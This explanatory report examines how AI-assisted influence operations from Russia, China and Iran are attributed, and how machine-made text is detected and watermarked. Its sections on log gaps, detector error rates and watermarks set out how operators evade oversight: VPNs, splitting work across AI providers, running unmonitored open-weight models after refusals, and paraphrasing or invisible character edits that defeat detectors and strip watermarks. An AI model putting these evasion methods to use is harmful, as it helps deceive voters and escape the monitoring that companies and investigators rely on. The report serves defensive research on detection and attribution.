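People tend to tell a chatbot what a text is for, because they get better results that way. OpenAI reports that a user who wrote about African politics told ChatGPT that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The same user pasted in corrections in Russian and said they came from a manager. In the Rudnev case, a user in Pakistan asked for help with instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day. The Rybar user asked for help with plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

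Such prompts would be very useful to a British prosecutor who has to prove what a defendant knew or intended, once investigators had tied the account to a person. But they may describe plans that no one carried out. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the Rybar proposals.

In the most detailed case, a ChatGPT user had the chatbot polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against China's critics at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents and an effort to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, organised around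 five main topics and listing the hashtags the operators had launched.

OpenAI searched for one of the hashtags, an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October onward. It appeared alongside memes about American tariffs and Takaichi's supposed far-right links. An outsider could have noticed the hashtag and written a report about it, but is much less likely to have also drafted the plan two weeks earlier.

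Other matches are weaker because the information was already public. The user described spreading false news of the death of Jie Lijian, a Chinese dissident, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported such rumours in 2023, so the user could have read about them. Some claims had no public trace, including one that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove everything the user wrote.

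People who write status reports also have a reason to exaggerate, since their superiors read them. According to one report, 300 operators were at work in the user's province. Another listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. The second claim is easier to believe, because someone trying to impress a superior is unlikely to invent a success rate below 0.3 per cent.

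OpenAI linked the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". If the person was a serving officer, the finding comes close to the top of the attribution ladder, because the police are part of the state rather than a proxy for it. But "associated with" could also describe a contractor, and OpenAI did not publish the evidence for the link. Investigators would also need to show that the officer's superiors had approved the campaign. The status reports suggest that they had, but the reports came from one user, and OpenAI has no other evidence of approval.

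In the two Chinese cases from June 2026, attribution depended heavily on what the operators happened to mention. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the posts about data centres to accounts that "likely" originated in China. It adds that the operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The operators had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports, and had uploaded a document on influencing public opinion and keeping accounts hidden from platforms. This evidence supports a finding about the kind of organisation and client involved, though OpenAI named neither.

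The other group, whose prompts contained public-security terms, posted about tariffs and technology. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish precisely which institution the operators belonged to. Police officers use public-security terms, but contractors who write reports for them might too.

### The International Burke Institute

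The International Burke Institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI came across the institute while investigating AI-generated social media posts and published its findings in August 2026.

The operators prompted in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They mostly asked for comments promoting the institute's articles, which OpenAI then found on five platforms. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels about five countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. An ordinary admirer of the institute would not have needed to do most of this.

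The logs were of little help with the website because OpenAI's models had not produced its articles, so OpenAI had to study the articles as any outsider would. It sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another article called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. The writer had probably used a translation program on a draft in one of those languages.

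The copying is strong evidence that the institute was a sham, but it does not show who created it. The mistranslation suggests a Slavic speaker, and the prompts show that Russian speakers were promoting the site. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but did not publish its basis for ruling out Russian speakers elsewhere, such as in Israel, where the institute claimed an address and which has a large Russian-speaking population. The words "very likely" are easy to miss because the title of OpenAI's report describes the campaign simply as "from Russia".

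Some online traces suggested that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles. They may have been partners in the deception or believed they were working for a real institute. OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the institute or to the operators in Russia.

Meta used information from OpenAI to remove seven Facebook accounts, nine Facebook Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Both companies traced the operation to a place, the third step of the ladder. OpenAI could tell at least two operators apart by their prompts, but neither company named the operators, their employer or a client. The findings were enough to justify closing the accounts but would not support an EU sanctions listing.

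### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI described two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. It named the Russian one Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to unidentified superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

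Those reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire at the think tank (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the think tank, since someone who only watched it or worked for it would not be making such decisions.

An investigator without the logs could easily have taken the centre for genuine. It presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its local staff did real research, apparently without knowing about the Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work appeared to be the staff's own. A ban that punished everyone who worked for a foreign front would punish these staff first, because they used their real names.

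The operators' boasts were less reliable. They claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish report on it provoked a member of the European Parliament, according to NPR. This coverage confirms that the event took place but not that the operators caused it, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with. A copy of the forged email, obtained from one of the schools, would be much better evidence.

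Similar doubts apply to the suggested link with Politology. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) calls this network the historical influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) reports that they also claimed credit for actions others had already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

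Both facts would make sense if the operators belonged to Politology. But people also look up their rivals, and operators who took credit for others' work might well have taken credit for Politology's. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations, and it named no Russian government body.

The link to Politology would matter because journalists have reported, from leaked files, that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took over Politology. Anyone blaming the SVR for Dark Clark would therefore have to prove that the operators worked for Politology and that the SVR directed this particular work. Lautman adds that INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions belonging to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic, but did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI could perhaps find out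 by comparing the payment details on the ChatGPT invoices with those of the accounts it banned.

The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Antoniuk reports that the accounts appeared to originate in Iran and that the operators used VPNs and prompted mostly in Persian. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a for-hire campaign run by a commercial firm, but could not identify the firm. The public evidence therefore does not show who the client was, or even whether the client was Iranian.

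### What the logs miss

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia or China, so anyone who uses ChatGPT there has to disguise their location. Using a VPN is poor evidence against anyone, because students and dissidents in those countries need one too. Investigators have to rely more on language and working hours, which can fit several places. In one case that resembled an attempt by a foreign intelligence service to recruit Americans, OpenAI noted that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Singapore uses the same characters and is in the same time zone, and a careful impostor could fake both clues. OpenAI judged only that the accounts "likely" originated in China.

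Operators also divide their work between AI companies. The user who wrote about Angola's president asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation from Russia that used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI might then have the script while another company has the video, so neither could see the whole operation from its own logs.

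A disclosure from one company can still lead to demands for action. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that a Russian agent had used Claude to produce material discrediting opposition politicians in the Central African Republic. An opposition group there then called for an investigation, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026). Any investigators would need to know whether "agent" here means an intelligence officer or a freelancer, and would probably also need to ask other AI companies about the same person.

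An AI company has no better evidence than an outside researcher about content that never passed through its models. The memes about Takaichi, for example, did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, although the Pixiv account that posted two of them had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The operators had probably used another AI tool, so OpenAI could not look up who had generated the pictures.

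The largest gap comes from open-weight models, because an operator who runs one on a private machine sends no prompts to any company. The Chinese user's status reports described systematic use of locally run models, mostly Chinese, for monitoring, translation and writing. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it had previously caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

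OpenAI learned about the locally run models only because the user had ChatGPT polish the reports. If the user had used Qwen for that too, OpenAI would still have seen the request for help with the plan against Takaichi, but not the report that the campaign had gone ahead or the hashtags it used to find the posts. ChatGPT's refusal to help with the plan did not stop the campaign, and a user who expects refusals has a good reason to switch to a model that no company monitors.

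Investigators can still find evidence when an operation uses an open-weight model. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their prompts to DeepSeek, which would have a record, although a foreign investigator would probably struggle to get it. If operators rent a server to run the model, the hosting company has their payment details but would not normally keep their prompts unless the law required it. The social platform can still see the accounts that post the results, but without the prompts, investigators lack direct evidence of the operation's purpose.

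Some operators still use monitored models. The June campaigns used ChatGPT, an American chatbot, to criticise American technology, and OpenAI could not say why the operators chose it. Perhaps it wrote better English, or they did not expect to be monitored. The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, so they are a poor guide to how often AI companies would catch careful ones.

### How far outsiders can check the findings

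AI companies decide which cases to publish, and some of those cases serve their interests. The June report concerned a campaign against data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. But it also described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The attribution may well be right, but even a mistaken one would have supported OpenAI's case for building data centres.

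The June report's evidence is weaker where OpenAI is itself the victim. A group of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine. It called the group's connection to the campaign about tariffs "likely" because the accounts reposted the campaign's content and because accounts from both groups quoted the same tweet within a few hours. Genuine critics of OpenAI might also quote that tweet, though these accounts were new and had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended them all.

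Geopolitics may also affect where a company looks. In June OpenAI said its mission requires it to disrupt attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI. OpenAI's list of cases, like Meta's totals, may therefore partly reflect where investigators looked. But the list also includes operations with no obvious state backer, such as the Rudnev network.

A harder problem is that outsiders cannot read the full logs. OpenAI publishes some screenshots and describes selected prompts, but the rest of a conversation could change their meaning. For example, a request for 20 fake comments might come from a novelist or a disinformation researcher. OpenAI's reports do not give a false positive rate, so readers cannot tell how often it bans such people by mistake. The February, June and August 2026 reports also do not attach percentages to "likely" or "very likely".

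Outsiders can check some of the findings, though. The Chinese user claimed that operators had created Bluesky accounts in the names of dissidents. OpenAI found five accounts impersonating one of them, Hui Bo, and a search that anyone could repeat with a free online tool showed that all five were created on 5 December 2024. In the Iranian case, OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the fake journalists, but reporters traced some of the outlets. NPR reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists in the Middle East Monitor.

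These checks confirm what appeared in public, but not that a particular ChatGPT user wrote it. The best available test of that is another company's records. The investigation of the user who wrote about Angola's president began with a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook Pages that had published the user's work. OpenAI reports that Facebook's public settings showed a few of the Pages had administrators in places including Russia and Ukraine. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that the account likely originated in Russia, but does not prove it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a detailed report from Anthropic also allowed OpenAI to link an operation on Claude to the actor behind one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

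The technical indicators that Meta shares can prompt similar checks, which are most useful when the second company finds something new. In the Burke case, Meta began with OpenAI's information, so the two findings are not fully independent. But Meta could examine log-ins and devices that OpenAI had never seen. A second report that only repeated OpenAI's conclusion would have given a court no additional evidence.

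## Detecting machine-made text, images and video

An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no prompts with any AI company, but the posts still have to appear in public, where anyone can examine them without a warrant or a platform's help. Examining them can settle the first step of the attribution ladder, whether a machine produced the content, and sometimes gives a hint about later steps.

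Detecting machine-made content matters more for enforcing some rules than others. Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour and the British interference offence cover fake personas whether a person or a chatbot wrote their posts. The EU's labelling duties apply only to AI-made content, so an authority that enforces them has to prove that the content was made by AI.

### How text detectors work

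A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks a likely one. Its text therefore tends to be predictable to other language models, whereas people more often choose words a model would rate as unlikely. One family of detectors uses this difference by running a text through a language model, measuring how probable each token was, and flagging text that is too predictable.

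Some human writing, such as recipes and legal notices, is also predictable. Binoculars, a well-known detector, allows for this by using two related language models. It measures the average surprise of the words in the text, where a word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability one model gave it. It divides this by the average surprise, under the same model, of words chosen by the other model. In a passage where almost anything could come next, both averages rise, so the ratio changes little. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

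Another type of detector is a classifier trained on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine" to learn which features separate them. These classifiers can be very accurate on text that resembles their training data, but an operator's text may not resemble it. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study funded by Canada's defence department, examines models given extra training to produce human-like social media posts. An operator can train an open-weight model this way in private, so a detector's developers may never see a sample of its output.

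### Error rates on edited and short text

Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both the true positive rate (the share of machine-made texts caught) and the false positive rate, as with the detectors tested on Telegram channels.

In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) compared 17 existing detectors with their own, using a threshold that would flag only about one human text in a thousand. The machine-made texts came from RAID, a collection of texts by 11 language models, some of them edited to avoid detection. Binoculars, one of the existing detectors, caught 75.5 per cent of the unedited texts, 45.9 per cent of those paraphrased by a program and 14.5 per cent of those with words swapped for synonyms. Character changes invisible to a reader reduced the rate to below 5 per cent, though cleaning the text first brought it back to around 60 per cent. There were only about 50 texts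 for each kind of edit, so these percentages are rough.

Cui and colleagues' own detector, which combines Binoculars with a small trained classifier, caught 55.5 per cent of all the texts. Another trained classifier caught 82.8 per cent, but they could not rule out a false positive rate above 1 per cent in every type of writing they tested. They trained their own detector on text from the same 11 models and with the same kinds of edits as the test. A platform cannot do that if it does not know which model an operation uses.

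A detector's performance can also depend on the models it uses. When the researchers replaced Binoculars' usual two models with a newer pair, the share of machine-made texts it caught after cleaning fell from 50.5 to 1.3 per cent. A court told that Binoculars had flagged a post would need to know which version was used and at what threshold. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a comparison of 26 detectors, found that several scored much better on measures that ignore the threshold than on measures that depend on it.

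Where Cui and colleagues report the length of their edited texts, the average is roughly 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Most social media comments are far shorter, which gives a detector much less to measure. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, therefore excluded anything under 250 tokens. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its detector did not reliably catch machine-written comments and could not score the shortest posts. In that study, posts and comments from 2024–25 scored almost the same as those from 2021–22, most of which predate ChatGPT. Few Reddit users may be posting machine-written comments, but this detector would give much the same scores if many were.

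Influence operations use whatever language their audience reads, but the RAID texts in this test are in English, so the same rates may not hold for posts in Armenian or Persian. Cui and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors treat some human writers differently from others, such as people writing in a second language. An immigrant who complains about the Harbour naval base in careful, textbook sentences may be more likely to trigger a false alarm than a native speaker making the same complaint.

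### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform scans one million posts, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, come from an influence operation that writes everything with AI. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them flags 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000 posts, it adds 9,900 innocent ones. More than half of the flagged posts are then innocent, even though the detector classifies nearly 99 per cent of all posts correctly. This happens because the base rate, the share of posts that come from the operation, is low.

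A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the operation. At the rates for Binoculars on paraphrased text, the detector would flag 4,590 of the operation's posts and 990 innocent ones. About 82 per cent of the flags would be correct, but the detector would miss more than half of the operation's posts.

This calculation is too generous, because it assumes that everyone outside the operation writes without AI. Suppose ordinary people used a chatbot for 5 per cent of the other 990,000 posts. The first detector would correctly flag 44,550 of those posts as machine-written and wrongly flag 9,405 human-written posts. Only one flagged post in seven would come from the operation. Even a perfect detector could not solve this problem, because it would flag every post that ordinary people wrote with a chatbot.

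The 5 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Even with its strict threshold, *Machines in the Crowd?* found that machine-made text reached 8.5 per cent of the long posts and comments in a forum for teenagers in February 2023, and 1.3 per cent in the main politics forum that September. Some AI-written posts are deceptive but not political. For example, Meta recently acted against more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud.

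A platform could reasonably use flags like these to decide which accounts to check for shared phone numbers or payment cards. Closing accounts on the flags alone would mostly punish people who had nothing to do with the operation.

### One post and a whole network

Better detectors might reduce the false positives, but there is a limit to how good a detector can be. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

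AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC, the ranking measure that Silva and colleagues used for accounts, is here the chance that a detector rates a random machine-made text as more suspicious than a random human one. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. TV is 0 if people and machines are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

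The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The formula is the area under the curve that plots this maximum true positive rate against every false positive rate from 0 to 1.

If TV is 0.1 for a single short post, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, which is little better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human posts can then catch at most 11 per cent of machine-made ones. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a TV of at least 0.55. Nobody knows the TV of posts on a real platform, so the formula does not prove that detection is already hopeless. But TV falls as models imitate people more closely, and past a certain point no improvement to the detector can make up for that.

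Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that investigators often have more than one text. For n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance between the distributions of human-written and machine-written collections approaches 1 exponentially as n grows.

Suppose, for example, that 55 per cent of machine-made posts have some feature, such as a certain sentence rhythm, and 45 per cent of human posts have it too. An investigator would learn almost nothing from finding it in one post. But among 200 posts, about 110 would have the feature if a machine wrote them and about 90 if people did. An investigator who attributed the posts to a machine whenever more than 100 had the feature would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 posts and a threshold of 500, the error rate would fall below 0.1 per cent.

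Both results can therefore be correct. A network's entire output could be very strong evidence, even though a single comment may never be good evidence. In the Harbour case, 200 accounts that posted for six weeks would supply several thousand texts.

The exponential improvement depends on the texts being independent and coming from one source. Twenty versions of the same talking point are not independent, and many networks mix AI-written posts with copied or human-written ones. Investigators must also first group the accounts by some other means, such as shared devices. If they choose accounts because the posts sound machine-made, testing for that same quality is bound to give a positive result. Even a sound result would establish only that the group wrote with AI.

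### Watermarks in text

An AI company can make its model's text easier to detect by changing how the model chooses words. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this. Before the model writes each word, the software randomly puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list" and makes the model somewhat more likely to pick a word from it. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector can reconstruct the lists and count the green words.

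Someone who writes without the model will hit green words only by chance. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of words and g the number of green ones, the test is

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of random variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 65 per cent of the words in a text are. A text of 200 words then has 130 green words instead of the expected 100, and z is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 human texts would score that high by chance. With 40 words, the length of an ordinary comment, z is only about 1.9, and about one in 35 human texts would score that high. A platform that flagged every comment with a z of 1.9 or more would wrongly flag nearly 30,000 out of a million human comments.

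Five 40-word comments from the same account total 200 words, so testing them together brings z back to 4.2. As with the other detectors, a network of accounts is easier to test than a single post, provided the comments do not simply repeat each other.

Google has used another method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024 and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's version. A model normally uses a random number to choose between two equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text fit it. The method can't mark words that have no suitable alternative, such as those in the title of a book.

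OpenAI calls its text watermarking method textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in tests on writing about psychology, with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where a writer has less freedom to choose words. The method limits how much the watermark can reduce the variety of the model's answers, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this limit makes the watermark harder to detect.

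Rewriting weakens any of these marks, because the new words carry no signal. Changing a quarter of the words cut OpenAI's detection rate to 17 per cent. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. A partial rewrite often leaves some of the original phrasing, so a longer sample may still give a clear result. Failing to find a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

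Finding a watermark does not prove deception either. Anthropic's mark appears in translations because Claude chooses every word of them. A fisherman who wrote his objection to the Harbour base in his first language and had Claude translate it would publish a fully watermarked text that expressed his own opinion. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes a similar point about press offices that use Claude to tidy or translate a statement a person drafted.

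### The EU's marking duties

Companies had little commercial reason to watermark text. OpenAI shelved a plan to do so in 2024, after almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems produce.

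The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of older systems until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The duty now covers both. A provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

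A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the section for AI providers. Under the code, providers are expected to add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, but keeping a searchable record of outputs is optional, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Tech Policy Press reports that providers rely on their own tests of these marks because no widely accepted test exists yet. A court would therefore have trouble comparing companies' claimed error rates.

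For influence operations, the largest gap is the exemption for short texts. The code excludes texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the United Nations University. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with the main providers. The reason is sensible, but most comments and many posts are shorter than 150 words.

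Coverage also varies between companies. Anthropic marks the output of its current models worldwide, though its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not mark text reliably under certain settings. OpenAI is introducing watermarks for ChatGPT users in the EU and leaves it to business customers who build on its models to switch them on. An operator outside the EU who uses ChatGPT to write to European voters may therefore get unmarked text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that would add a mark, and can leave the mark out.

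The Act also requires those who publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label them clearly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). If the Harbour country were in the EU, an unlabelled AI-written article against the base could break this rule no matter who paid for it. The authority would still have to find the publisher. The rule also exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, and a detector can't show whether anyone did that.

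### Images, audio and video

An image has more room for a watermark than a short comment does, because a program can slightly alter thousands of pixels without visible effect. An image file can also carry a signed provenance record, which describes how the image was made or edited. The usual standard for these records is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software use. The record's cryptographic signature lets anyone check which organisation issued it.

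OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company now uses both signed records and watermarks. A signed record holds more information than a watermark, but a screenshot, a resize or an upload to some platforms can remove it. A watermark is more likely to survive. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and opened a public tool that checks for either mark. If the tool finds neither, it doesn't report whether the image came from OpenAI.

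The two kinds of mark can also fail in different ways. A valid signature is very hard to forge, so a signed record is strong evidence that a particular company's software handled the file. A watermark detector's result is statistical, so it can miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its image tool. Neither mark shows whether a picture is misleading, and a genuine photograph of a protest in another country can deceive voters with no AI involved.

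OpenAI began putting SynthID watermarks in supported audio only in July 2026, and its public tool now checks for them. A faked voice message may reach a journalist as a recording of a phone call or a forwarded clip, without its original metadata. OpenAI's announcement does not say how often the watermark survives such handling. If there is no watermark, investigators can compare the clip with genuine recordings of the speaker, but a convincing clone reproduces that person's voice and contains very little evidence of who made it.

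Meta reported that AI-generated video in the operations it removed in the first half of 2026 remained "distinguishable through forensic analysis in most cases we reviewed". This is encouraging for investigators who have the original file and time to study it. But "most" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent, and Meta did not report how often the same analysis mistakes real footage for fake. It also reviewed only videos from networks it had caught.

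The quality of AI-generated content is improving. One of those networks, which promoted a party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, made videos of invented people whose faces matched their AI-generated profile photographs. Meta notes that this would previously have taken a lot of manual work. The network also targeted Armenians abroad, and its likely AI-generated personas included "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan. A viewer who compared Ani's posts would have found no inconsistency in her appearance.

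### Which model, and whose hands

A mark can sometimes identify the company behind the model. Anthropic's key works only on text from Claude, so a strong match points to Claude. A signed record identifies its issuer. Unmarked text is much harder to trace, because detectors such as Binoculars test only whether a machine wrote it, and different models can have similar phrasing, especially if one was trained on another's output.

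Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's text watermark identifies the user. Anthropic says that its watermark and key contain nothing about the person, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's detector shows only whether it finds a mark. A company could probably design a watermark that identified each customer, but this would expose anonymous dissidents as well as people running influence operations.

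The content may contain other clues, such as the mistranslation that pointed to a Slavic speaker in the Burke Institute case. Such clues will probably become rarer as operators use language models to translate, and an impostor can plant them. The choice of tools is also a poor guide to who is responsible, since Meta found AI-generated video both in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in networks run by companies for hire.

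A watermark is most useful for identifying which company to ask for records. Regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers can already apply to use Anthropic's detector. If the detector found Claude's mark across the longer Harbour posts, investigators could ask Anthropic to search its logs for the same text.

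## Leaked files, indictments and declassified intelligence

If Anthropic found the Harbour posts in its logs, it could tell investigators which account had requested them, but probably not who had paid for the work. That information is usually in contracts, invoices and messages between a contractor and its client. Outsiders see these only if somebody leaks, steals, seizes or intercepts them.

Most public findings that a government was behind an influence operation depend on inside information of this kind. How much it adds varies widely, as two Russian campaigns, a Chinese company and Romania's 2024 presidential election show.

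### Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency

EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed the Doppelgänger campaign in September 2022 after finding invented pro-Russian articles on copies of European news sites. Meta attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency (SDA) later that year. It published no leaked documents in support, so it probably identified the company from its own records. Platform evidence can therefore sometimes identify an organisation, but Meta's finding did not identify the SDA's client.

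In July 2023 the EU sanctioned the SDA in connection with the war in Ukraine. The listing had legal effects that Meta's finding lacked. It added little public proof, because the EU publishes its reasons for a listing but usually not the evidence behind them.

Much stronger evidence of a link to the Kremlin came in September 2024. The US Justice Department seized 32 web domains and released an FBI agent's sworn statement, with internal SDA plans and notes of meetings with Russian officials attached. According to Martin, this was when US prosecutors first identified Sergey Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official. That month, several European news outlets also reported on a leak of internal SDA files, which let outsiders read how the agency described its work to the people paying for it.

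The sworn statement only had to show a judge probable cause to seize the domains, and the SDA was not there to dispute it. An indictment may also go unchallenged, because Russian defendants rarely appear in American courts, although one company did in the Concord case.

The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, has also obtained hacked correspondence between SDA employees and the presidential administration. It reports that Kiriyenko discussed a propaganda campaign in the West as early as spring 2022 with Ilya Gambashidze, the political consultant who later ran Doppelgänger. That summer the Kremlin decided to launch the operation in five European countries. If the messages are authentic, they are close to the strongest possible evidence of state responsibility, because they show officials planning the operation before it began.

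The campaign continued after it was exposed. According to Meta's August 2026 report, Doppelgänger disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January and returned in March with adverts aimed at Hungary's election. In late May it resumed targeting France and Germany. The SDA had meanwhile started smaller campaigns, including one with ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine.

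Meta's published evidence for this link includes redirect chains and geofencing, which shows a web page only to visitors from chosen countries. Doppelgänger had used both before, but Meta had described them in its 2023 and 2024 reports, so an imitator could have copied them. Meta presumably also had log-in or payment records that it did not publish.

Meta attributed two more networks to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. One was the Armenian network whose personas included "Ani". The other, which ANO Dialog ran with a Russian public relations firm, had 69 Facebook accounts and 58 Pages. It ran opinion polls with leading questions and advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics. In Moldova, it ran the polls under the name of an invented research institute.

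ANO Dialog and Doppelgänger outsourced work to the same contractor. This supports the US Justice Department's earlier finding that ANO Dialog was involved in Doppelgänger's infrastructure. But contractors can have several unrelated clients, so a shared contractor is weaker evidence than an internal plan. The city government's role in founding ANO Dialog doesn't show that any official ordered these networks.

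When the EU sanctioned the SDA and 24 of its staff on 16 November 2026, it made the alleged chain of command part of its official position. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026), the EU described the agency's projects as "funded, directed and supervised" by the presidential administration. The Insider adds that the Council's decision names both Kiriyenko and Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin employee who helps oversee the daily work.

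Martin reports that Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees. The main practical change was that the EU could now use additional measures against the SDA, such as banning transactions that involve its servers.

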